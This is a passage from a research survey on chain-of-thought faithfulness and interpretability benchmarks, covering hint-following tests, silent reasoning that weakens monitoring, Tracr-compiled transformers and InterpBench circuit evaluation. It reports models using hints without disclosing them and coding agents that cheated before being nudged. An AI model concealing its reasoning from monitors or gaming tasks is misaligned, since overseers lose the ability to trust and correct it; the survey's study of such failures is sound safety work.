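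The count of three failures could be too high or too low. Ten failed attempts in a row don't prove that a problem is beyond a model, since they are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. If a model did solve a problem honestly, METR would have counted its chain as a failure, and the true number would be smaller than three. METR could also have missed failures, because it checked by hand only the chains that OpenAI's o3 had already marked as unfaithful.

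The result also depends on how METR got the models to use the clues. By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that pressed the models to use them. A model told to use a clue may be more open about using it than one that comes across the clue on its own.

Dhoot made a related comparison in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), repeating an earlier Google DeepMind experiment on eleven models from six families. Each model was given questions it could usually answer correctly, with hints that pointed to wrong options. Simple hints stated the option, while complex hints encoded it, for example as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 2, which stands for C.

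Every model chose a given wrong option more often when a simple hint pointed to it than when there was no hint, even counting only the responses that didn't mention the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was never more than 5 points. When models used a complex hint, they generally worked it out explicitly.

This supports the finding that models write down reasoning they can't do silently. But Dhoot points out that the models may have followed complex hints less often either because they couldn't decode them silently or because they were less willing to follow a hint once they had reasoned about it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

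### Leaving out a hint and giving a false reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. They argue that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the explanation false.

Zaman and Srivastava tested the idea on three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Hint tests marked at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. With the professor hint, it changed in about 20% to 40% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, and mostly in fewer than 20% for the other two models. By this test, some of the chains affected the answer, but most did not.

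They also find that a chain can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. In the cancer example, the hint might lead the model to write an argument for fish, and the argument might then lead it to choose fish. The chain would correctly describe the last step but omit the hint that led to it. If the model, having seen the hint, would have chosen fish even without the argument, then the argument is false as an explanation. A hint test gives the same result in both cases, so it is better to treat Anthropic's 25% and 39% as rates of mentioning hints than as rates of faithfulness.

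Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is less convincing. They sampled 128 chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma with 16 chains, and they take the rise as a sign that the shorter samples were merely incomplete. But the other two models stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual markers the chance hardly rose.

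But the score would rise for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If a model did so in 13% of its chains, independently and at the same rate on every question, at least one of 16 chains would mention the hint about 90% of the time. A user normally reads only one chain, which would still omit the hint 87% of the time. The measure separates hints that a model sometimes mentions from those it almost never mentions, but it can't show whether a particular chain gives false reasons.

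### Who decides whether a chain mentions the hint

Even the measured rate at which models mention a hint depends on the classifier used. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which twelve open models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint, then scored all of them with three classifiers.

A program that looked for 38 patterns of wording counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful. The same program, with a panel of three language models to judge the cases it missed, counted 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

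The largest disagreement was over hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The program with the panel counted 97.3% of those chains as faithful, and Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the program with the panel accepted the chain, and in two cases only Claude did. A chain might mention that a professor prefers C and then give other reasons for choosing C. Whether it counts as faithful depends on whether the researcher requires a chain only to mention the hint or to present it as the reason for the answer.

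The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve with the panel version and seventh with Claude. DeepSeek R1 scored 94.8% with the panel version and 74.8% with Claude, both far above Anthropic's 39%, though the studies used different prompts and versions of the model. Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct. Researchers who compare models need to use the same classifier throughout, and they should check that the ranking holds with a different one.

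### Measuring the need for writing again

METR's result applies only to clues that a model can't use without writing, and that set shrinks as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

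A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's estimates of how hard a mathematics problem AI models can solve without written working. The estimates give difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. That time was about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about 6 minutes for the best of the models tested earlier.

This will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training gives them lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Developers try to lower perplexity anyway because it makes models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks all the leading developers to publish how perplexity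 relates to reasoning without written steps in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

A clue that required writing in 2025 may therefore not require it now. If GPT-6 Astra can count the 54 characters and add 4,002 without writing, then METR's three failures in 21,272 chains are weak evidence of how openly it would use that clue. Researchers have to repeat the measurement for every new model and type of clue.

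Dhoot's results show how much models differ, even at a single point in time. For each model and type of hint, Dhoot subtracted the accuracy of immediate answers from the accuracy with written reasoning. Most of the models could solve simple logic puzzles immediately, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed to write out their reasoning. Most needed to do so for hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Models did not usually use this ability to hide what they were doing. Across all combinations of model and hint, they failed to mention the hint in fewer than 30% of the cases where they followed it. But a model that can work out a hint silently doesn't need to write about it, and further training could change whether it does.

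Testing a model on immediate answers can understate its ability. A model that gets none of 100 right could have a true success rate as high as 3%. Some of Dhoot's models also gave no answer when they had to reply immediately, possibly because of the format rather than a lack of ability.

A model may also not need to write out its work because the task is easier than it looks. One of Dhoot's multiplication hints asks for (42098 × 4657) mod 4. The remainder after division by 4 depends only on a number's last two digits. Here those are 98 and 57, which leave remainders of 2 and 1, so the answer is 2 × 1 = 2. A model that knows this rule never has to multiply the large numbers. Dhoot found that accuracy without writing hardly changed between three-digit and five-digit numbers, as expected if models used the shortcut, though the same was true of other types of hint. Asking for the remainder modulo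 97 would test multiplication better, because that remainder depends on every digit.

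## Compiling a known program into a transformer

Researchers can also choose the computation in advance. They write it as a program, and a compiler turns the program into the weights of a transformer. The result is a *compiled model*, which involves no training. Because the researchers already know the model's computation, they don't have to infer it from its answers.

### RASP, a language for transformers

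The program can use only operations that a transformer can perform. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a language with this restriction, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language).

In RASP, a *sequence operation* takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length. Two are built in. For the input "xacx", `tokens` returns x, a, c, x and `indices` returns the positions 0, 1, 2, 3.

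A programmer can build new sequences with two kinds of step. An *elementwise* step, such as doubling every number, computes each entry from entries at the same position. A *select-aggregate* step moves information between positions. It uses a *selector*, a yes-or-no grid that specifies which positions each position reads from, and averages the values there. For example, if each position selects itself and everything before it, the values 10, 20, 30 become 10, 15, 20.

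| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Sequence operation | Values in the residual stream |
| Elementwise step | MLP block |
| Selector | Attention pattern |
| Select-aggregate step | Attention head |

RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues' software calculated how many layers and heads a program needs, but it did not produce weights.

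A trained network may do a task differently from a RASP program for the same task. Weiss and colleagues' sorting program needs two layers, but they trained one-layer transformers that sorted with 99% accuracy. These transformers spread their attention almost evenly over the input. They had apparently learned to count how often each token occurred and work out the sorted list from the counts.

### Tracr's six steps

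Lindner and colleagues' Tracr produces the weights as well. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it as follows:

1. It draws a graph of which values depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on the tokens, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the positions.
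2. It lists the values that each operation could return, which is possible because the researcher fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. For inputs of up to four tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, using hand-designed components. The test for "x" becomes an MLP block that works as a lookup table, and the selector and average together become an attention head.
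4. It assigns the components to layers. The head needs `is_x`, so it has to come after the MLP block. Tracr's transformers alternate between attention and MLP layers and start with attention, so this model has an idle attention layer, the MLP block, the head and an idle MLP layer.
5. It gives each value its own dimensions in the residual stream and connects the components.
6. It converts the assembled model into ordinary weight matrices.

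### Following "xacx" through the network

The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, so it stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input token, its position, and a constant 1. At the "a", for instance, the dimensions for token a, position 1, and the constant all hold 1. The other two dimensions hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

| Value | Written by | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
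| Dimension for token x | Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Position | Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Constant | Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | First MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | Second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first attention layer changes nothing. The first MLP layer then writes a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x".

The head in the second attention layer gives every pair of positions a score, and Tracr sets the scores to 100 for selected positions and 0 for the rest. At the "c", the selected positions are the first "x", the "a" and the "c" itself. A transformer converts scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total, so each of these three positions gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3 and the last "x" gets almost none. The head then averages the three values of `is_x`, which are 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3 into `frac_prevs`. The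 last MLP layer changes nothing, and the model outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Every input also begins with an extra token, a start marker, because attention weights always add up to 1, even when a selector picks no positions. In this head the marker scores 50, so it gets nearly all the attention when the selector picks nothing and almost none otherwise.

### Sorting by counting smaller numbers

The sorting program uses the start marker to count. To sort 3, 1, 2, the network counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives that number's position in the sorted list. For 3, a head divides its attention equally among the two smaller numbers and the start marker, so each gets 1/3. Only the marker carries a 1, so the head outputs 1/3. The next MLP layer computes 1 ÷ (1/3) − 1 = 2, so 3 belongs at position 2, which is the last position because counting starts at 0. Another head then moves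 each number to its position.

The fraction program needs one working head, whereas sorting needs two in succession. The sorting model also has a dimension for each possible target position, and it stores a number's target by setting that dimension to 1 and the others to 0. Equal numbers would get the same target position, so a longer version of the program first adds to each number a small multiple of its position in the input.

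### The same answers from a different program

A different program can compute the same fractions by counting the x's and dividing by the number of tokens so far:

```
key = indices if tokens == "x" else 99
earlier_x = select(key, indices, <=)
count = selector_width(earlier_x)
frac_prevs = count / (indices + 1)
```

The operation `selector_width` counts the selected positions, as the sorting program does. The number 99 stands for a position beyond the end of the input, so no position selects a token that isn't an x.

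| Value | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `key` | 0 | 99 | 99 | 3 |
| `count` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tokens so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The averaging program and the counting program give the same answer on every input shorter than 100 tokens, so answers to those inputs can't distinguish the two compiled models. To tell them apart, a method has to find something inside the models that the two programs compute differently.

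The attention pattern might distinguish the two models. At the "c", the averaging model's head attends equally to x, a and c, while the counting model's head attends half to the first x and half to the start marker. An intervention gives stronger evidence. If a researcher changes the position stored at the "c" from 2 to 3 after the head has finished, the counting model divides by 4 and outputs 1/4. The averaging model no longer uses the position at that point, so it still outputs 1/3.

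Other interventions would not distinguish the two models. The averaging model outputs 2/3 at the "c" if `is_x` is set to 1 at the "a", and the counting model does too if its count at the "c" is raised to 2. A probe could also be misleading, because a sufficiently flexible one could recover a count from the averaging model's activations by multiplying the fraction by the number of tokens, even though the model never computes a count.

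Even the intervention on the position separates only these two programs. A third program could compute the fraction of tokens that are *not* x and subtract it from 1. Like the averaging program, it would still answer 1/3 after the position changed. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to check whether the head writes 1/3 or 2/3 at the "c".

Different RASP programs often give the same outputs. For *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs and compiled them into transformer weights. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% had identical code. They then trained a network to read a compiled model's weights and write the program. The network reproduced the original program exactly in 26% of cases and wrote a program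 with the same outputs in 73%.

The 73% figure is too generous for checking explanations. It includes harmless rewrites, such as replacing one formula with another that gives the same value at that point in the program, but it would also include the averaging program as a correct reading of the counting model. The 26% figure is too strict because it excludes the harmless rewrites. A fairer score would compare the intermediate values that the two programs compute.

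In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compared models without reading out their programs. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for duplicates. For each program, they trained 100 networks of different sizes to copy the compiled model's structure.

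Their method tests whether a network's activations are more like those of networks with the same program than those of networks with a different one. A score near 1 means the method can't distinguish two programs by their networks' activations, and a score near 0 means it almost always can. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with the duplicate-finding programs. The method can therefore show that two networks share a procedure, or part of one, but not what the procedure is.

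The six programs may not agree on every input. As Sun and Toneva describe it, one of them sorts the list and checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal. It would therefore accept a list of ten 5s, because all the gaps are 0. Only 10 of the 10 billion possible lists repeat a single number, so random testing would almost never reveal the mistake, though a proof could. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) develops automatic verification for programs in C-RASP, a simpler relative of RASP.

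### Getting enough programs

Testing an interpretability method properly takes many compiled models, and RASP programs are slow to write by hand. For *TracrBench* (2024), Thurnherr and Scheurer collected 121 programs with their compiled weights. A version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of them correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest.

They then tested whether language models could write 101 of the programs, using the other 20 as examples in the prompt. A generated program passed only if it satisfied Tracr's built-in validator, compiled without errors, and matched a Python function on 1,000 inputs, both when run as RASP and when compiled into a transformer. With five attempts at each program, GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 57 of the 101 and did worst on the longer ones. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was in expressing them in RASP rather than in the tasks themselves.

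These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models of 2025 and 2026 are far better at programming. There seems to be no published rerun with these newer models, and the closest recent tests used a different task. Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer that could add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, two agents had to build a transformer that runs programs. Both cheated at first, but after some nudging one of them produced a network that ran unfamiliar programs with over 99.5% accuracy.

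These agents know a lot about how transformers compute. But they found the weights by training, so the results don't show how well the agents write RASP. The results also don't provide ground truth about the computation, since a trained adder could use any of several methods.

### Recovering programs from trained networks

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler works only on Tracr's unusually simple weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes one for small transformers trained in the ordinary way. The decompiler first rewrites the whole network as a very long program in a dialect of RASP, then removes every part it can while the program still matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

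Huang and colleagues translated a four-layer network, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, into a program of 16,201,616 lines. They then reduced the program to three lines that count the characters and choose the most common one. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle inputs longer than those in its training data, and for none of the three on which it couldn't. It also worked for 9 of the 14 formal languages, such as strings of balanced brackets, on which networks could handle longer inputs.

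A recovered program is weaker ground truth than a compiled one because it may disagree with the network on up to one input in ten, but it can reveal methods that nobody had listed. Huang and colleagues' trained network, Tracr's program, and Weiss and colleagues' one-layer networks all sort correctly, but in different ways. Huang and colleagues' network writes the list one number at a time, each time finding the smallest number larger than the previous one. Tracr's program finds each number's position by counting how many numbers are smaller, and Weiss and colleagues' networks seem to have counted how often each token occurred.

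### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Most language models use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position before a layer uses them. Tracr leaves it out because its components rely on exact values. In the fraction program, a 1 in `is_x` means that the token is "x", but normalisation would change that 1 by an amount that depends on everything else stored at the position. In pretrained models, the scaling can vary by a factor of more than 250, according to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026).

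Compiled models are also much tidier than trained ones, with mostly zero weights and separate dimensions for each variable. A researcher can see where the x's are by looking at the `is_x` dimension. Trained networks pack many features into the same dimensions, so a method that works on Tracr's models may fail on ordinary ones.

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues are rightly more cautious. They point out that a method might depend on a property that trained networks have and compiled ones lack, so it could fail on a compiled model and still be useful.

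Each compiled model does only one task, which is a more basic limit for anyone studying explanations. The fraction model outputs fractions and can't write a sentence about how it got them. Researchers can use models like this to test the probes, circuit-finding methods and interventions they use to look inside a network, but not to find out whether a language model's own account of its reasoning is faithful.

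### What compression changed

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix that compresses what each layer writes to the stream and expands what each layer reads from it. They trained it so that the compressed model would match the original's final output and its output at every layer.

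The fraction model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions and found that the values that matter for the answer (the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions. The tokens a, b and c, which the program never needs to distinguish, were no longer represented. The positions shared dimensions with each other, as features often do in trained networks.

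After compression, the sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same values as the original's. The average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two sets of values point in the same direction, stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the models stored target positions. The original had a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number.

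The compressed model probably still works out where each number belongs and moves it there, but a more detailed description, including how it stores the positions, would now be false. Training changed only one matrix and explicitly rewarded copying every layer, yet it still made part of the label wrong, and this could not be detected from the sorting accuracy.

### Compilers since Tracr

Several later compilers start from other languages. ALTA, released in 2024, describes each MLP block as a set of rules. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modified ALTA to need fewer weights, partly by storing yes-or-no variables in one dimension instead of two. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) introduces PSL, a language inspired by the rule-based systems that cognitive scientists use to model thought.

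Other work puts compiled programs into pretrained language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model to reproduce a compiled model's values layer by layer, so researchers then have to check what the pretrained model learned. Sah's compiler avoids training by adding new dimensions to a pretrained model and writing an arithmetic circuit into them, with components designed to cancel the effects of normalisation. With the circuit added, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B answered 99.17% of 1,200 six-digit problems correctly, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B answered all of them correctly.

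Such a model could add by a known method and also explain how it added. Since the circuit computes carries, the explanation "I carried the 1" would be at least roughly true. But Sah keeps the circuit separate from the weights that handle language. If those weights have no access to the carries, the model's explanation would come from what it learned about arithmetic in training and would match the circuit only by coincidence.

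Agrawal's Qwenputer (2026) compiles a whole computer into a pretrained language model, and *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on it to compile one language model into another. If the inner model's weights came from training, researchers know how the outer model runs the inner one but not how the inner one reaches its answers, so they lack ground truth for that part of the computation.

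A compiler can also produce a transformer whose chain of thought is known to be part of the computation behind its answer. The code released with *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compiles Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape, into transformers that simulate them through a chain of thought. The researchers tested it by generating random machines and checking that each transformer wrote the expected sequence of tokens. Models like these could serve as a control for tests of faithfulness, because any result indicating that the chain of thought played no part in the answer would be wrong.

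## Training a realistic network to follow a known circuit

Tracr's compiled networks have known circuits, but they look very different from trained networks, and when one was compressed to make it more realistic, part of its label became false. Another approach is to train an ordinary network and reward it both for right answers and for doing each step of a chosen program in a chosen component. The weights then come from training, but the researcher still knows which components should do what.

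### Swapping values between two inputs

The method depends on *interchange interventions*. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, the source and the base, and copies one component's values from the source run into the base run. The researcher then makes the same swap in the program, where the correct result is easy to work out. If the component does the step assigned to it, the network and the program give the same output.

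Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both 1. It computes two internal values,

*h*₁ = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q*

*h*₂ = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*

and answers "true" if their sum is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The program stores *p* in one variable and *q* in another and then checks both, so *h*₁ should stand for *p* and *h*₂ for *q*.

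Suppose the base is *p* = 1, *q* = 1 and the source is *p* = 1, *q* = 0, and the researcher swaps *h*₁. Since *p* is 1 in both inputs, the program still answers "true" after the swap. In the network, *h*₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.45 because it depends slightly on *q*. The sum is now 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, which isn't greater than 1, so the network answers "false".

The network agreed with the program on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, an *interchange intervention accuracy* of 81.25%. A single training update raised this to 100%. *h*₁ still contained some of *q* after the update, but no longer enough to change any answer.

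*Interchange intervention training* produces such updates by minimising

*L*(interchange) = Σ Loss[*P*(*b*, *V* ← *s*), *N*(*b*, *V* ← *s*)]

where the sum runs over pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. *P*(*b*, *V* ← *s*) is the program's output for *b* when its variable *V* takes the value it has for *s*. *N*(*b*, *V* ← *s*) is the network's output for *b* when the components assigned to *V* take their values from *s*. The loss function measures how far apart the two outputs are, for example by squaring the difference.

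Geiger and colleagues tried to make networks generalise better by building known structure into them. Their method did better than the alternatives they tested on three tasks involving images, navigation and language. They also prove that a network with zero loss matches the program on every swap, and call such a program a faithful interpretation of the network. But the guarantee covers only the components that the researcher assigned to the program's variables.

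### Components outside the circuit

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong with the remaining components. A network has three components and outputs A + B − C. Component A computes 3*x* + 2, as intended, while B and C each compute *x*. B and C cancel, so the answer is always right. The table shows what happens when *x* is 1 and one component takes its value from a run with *x* = 4.

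| Component swapped | Output | Intended output | Does interchange training check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | No, but ordinary training does |
| A | 14 | 14 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 5 | No |
| C | 2 | 5 | No |

The network passes every test in training, yet B and C both affect its output. If a circuit-finding method correctly reported all three components, B and C would count as mistakes under the label.

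Gupta and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They trained transformers on 16 Tracr programs with the interchange loss, and in several of them components outside the intended circuit had a large effect on the output. Their solution, *strict interchange intervention training*, adds a second loss:

*L*(strict) = Σ Loss[*y*(*b*), *N*(*b*, *U* ← *s*)]

Here *y*(*b*) is the correct answer for the base and *U* is a component outside the circuit, so swapping *U* should not change the answer. In the example, swapping B gives 8 instead of 5, so the penalty with squared error is 9. For any two inputs, the penalty is the square of their difference, and it disappears for every pair only if B stops varying with *x*. The same applies to C. Because B and C cancel, the network can drop both without harming its answers.

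Training combines the strictness loss with the interchange loss and an ordinary loss for wrong answers. The best weight for the strictness loss depends on the program. In a test on four programs, giving it half the weight of the other losses worked best on average. Components outside the circuit began to affect the output at lower weights, and the intended components followed the program less closely at higher ones.

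### The InterpBench models

The result is InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs for tasks such as detecting spam keywords or removing repeated tokens. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. The remaining model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers had proposed for GPT-2.

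Gupta and colleagues gave the networks up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. They accepted each of the 16 main models only if, on held-out inputs, swapping an intended component always gave the program's output and swapping any other component never changed the output. Many of the 69 models they added later fall slightly short of 100% on these two measures. For example, the model that counts how often each token occurs scored 99.92% on the first and 99.62% on the second.

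To check whether the models are realistic, Gupta and colleagues compared them with ordinary networks, trained only to give right answers. For Tracr's fraction program, they compared the distribution of weights in one matrix, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. The strictly trained network was 0.16 away from the ordinary network, and the Tracr network was 6.87 away.

They also compared the networks' behaviour using ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. They ran ACDC at several levels of strictness, replaced the components it rejected with their average values, and measured each network's resulting accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks' accuracies was 0.80 for the strictly trained networks and 0.57 for Tracr's.

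This is good evidence that the models are more realistic than Tracr's, at least for networks of this size. It doesn't show that an ordinary network would solve the task with the same circuit, since nobody knows the ordinary networks' circuits. Networks trained without the strictness loss were slightly closer to the ordinary ones on both measures (0.12 and 0.86). Gupta and colleagues consider this difference too small to support a conclusion, but each added constraint could plausibly make a network a little less ordinary.

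### Weaknesses in the labels

The strictness loss makes components outside the circuit constant, but those constants can still contribute to the output. Suppose A computes 3*x*, B is always 2 and C is always 0. The output is still 3*x* + 2, and replacing A's value with its value from *x* = 4 still gives 14. Swapping B or C changes nothing, so the network passes every test even though A performs only part of the computation assigned to it. Setting B to zero, which is called *zero ablation*, lowers the output for *x* = 1 from 5 to 3.

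Gupta and colleagues report effects of this kind in their own models. One model subtracts the fraction of closing tokens from the fraction of opening tokens. Swapping components outside its circuit almost never changed the answer, but zeroing the median such component changed it 75% of the time. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable because it can put a network into a state that no input produces.

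They also replaced all the components outside the circuit with their average values at once. This would have changed nothing if those components were constant, but in the fraction model, almost none of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, a very wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. On the classification tasks, accuracy after this change ranged from 63% to 100%. Perhaps each component shifts the output too little to fail a test on its own, and the shifts add up. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing so many components at once also produces unnatural internal states.

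In the main 16 models, training swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time, so one could have served as a backup for another. For the 69 later models, each outside component had a 50% chance of being included in a joint swap, which discourages backups. Labels can also include too many components. In a model that copies its input, swapping one component labeled as part of the circuit had no effect on the output, so a method would lose marks for correctly leaving it out.

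### Scores of circuit-finding methods

Researchers can use known circuits to grade methods that search for circuits. Before InterpBench, they mostly used circuits worked out by hand, such as the one for names in GPT-2. When Gupta and colleagues tested that circuit, some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it, so if a method's result differs from the circuit, the error could be in the circuit.

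They compared ACDC with four other methods on the main 16 models:

- *Subnetwork Probing* learns which components a network can do without, and a variant does the same for connections.
- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, to estimate the effect of every connection at once.
- *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) averages the gradients at several points between two inputs, which makes the estimate more accurate.

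Each method was scored by AUROC, which here measures how well it ranked connections in the circuit above those outside it. ACDC was clearly better than EAP and the component version of Subnetwork Probing. It was also better than the connection version of Subnetwork Probing, by a tiny but statistically significant margin (p = 0.03). An earlier comparison, which relied partly on hand-made circuits, had found ACDC and Subnetwork Probing about equally good.

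ACDC's scores did not differ significantly from EAP-IG's (p = 0.10), which Gupta and colleagues take to mean that the two are equally good. But with 16 models, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Gupta and colleagues warn that gradients in their models are unusually small, possibly because they trained the models until they made no errors. Small gradients could put EAP and Subnetwork Probing at a disadvantage, since both rely on gradients, so the ranking may partly depend on how the models were trained.

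*MIB* gives further reason for caution. It trained its own model to follow a known circuit for the task with names. One version of EAP-IG scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.81, but another scored 0.71, below all three versions of plain EAP (0.73 to 0.78). Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences mean little.

The most surprising result was that measuring the exact effect of every connection by swapping its values scored 0.28, well below chance. The same procedure came first on GPT-2 with the same task, but nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit, so that score measured how well the selected circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that they used too few examples because the procedure is slow, and that testing connections separately can miss how they work together. Whatever the cause, a method can be good at finding a circuit that reproduces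 a model's behaviour and still be bad at finding the intended one.

Known circuits can also show whether a faster method loses accuracy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses regression to predict each component's activity from that of earlier components, without any interventions. On 16 InterpBench models, the resulting circuits were about as close to the true ones as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and the method was much faster. A method that only observes activity could link two components that respond to the same input feature, even if neither uses the other's output. Researchers would struggle to notice this mistake without a known circuit.

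### Adding more programs

Producing hundreds of these models may be hard, even though Tracr can compile a program automatically. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to add 30 more from TracrBench. One program did not compile within the time limit. They trained a transformer for each of the others with InterpBench's procedure, then checked whether it reproduced the program's behaviour on new inputs. 21 of the transformers failed this check, which left 8 usable models.

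At that rate, adding 100 models would take about 375 programs, far more than TracrBench has left. People or language models can write more programs, but training would still fail for most of them unless the procedure improves. Gupta and colleagues found that results for some programs varied considerably with the random seed and the weight of the strictness loss, so training might succeed for some of the 21 failures with different settings.

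A larger worry is that if simple programs are easier to train, a benchmark that keeps only successfully trained programs will underrepresent complicated ones and make methods look better than they should. Tan and colleagues' check also compared only outputs, so passing it doesn't confirm that a model follows the intended circuit.

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues started with 84 InterpBench models, excluding those for the task with names, and dropped 48 because their circuits were the same as those of 8 models they kept. For example, programs that double, triple or square each number can all have the same circuit, because each needs only a single MLP block. A circuit shows only where a computation happens, so researchers also need the program to check an explanation of what a model computes.

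Tan and colleagues used the models to test two new methods. *Graph Circuit Learning* trains a neural network on models with known circuits so that it can recognise circuits in others. After training on 25 models, it had a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 new ones. The other method, adapted from PGExplainer, fits a separate network to each model without using its known circuit, and had a median of 0.950. Both methods scored lower than EAP-IG.

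These figures come from circuits of ten fixed sizes. When Tan and colleagues used each method's full range of scores or settings instead, the ranking changed:

| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.960 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.945 |
| PGExplainer adaptation | 0.887 |

Plain EAP did poorly in Gupta and colleagues' comparison but ranks near the top here, so the earlier result may have depended on the models or the scoring.

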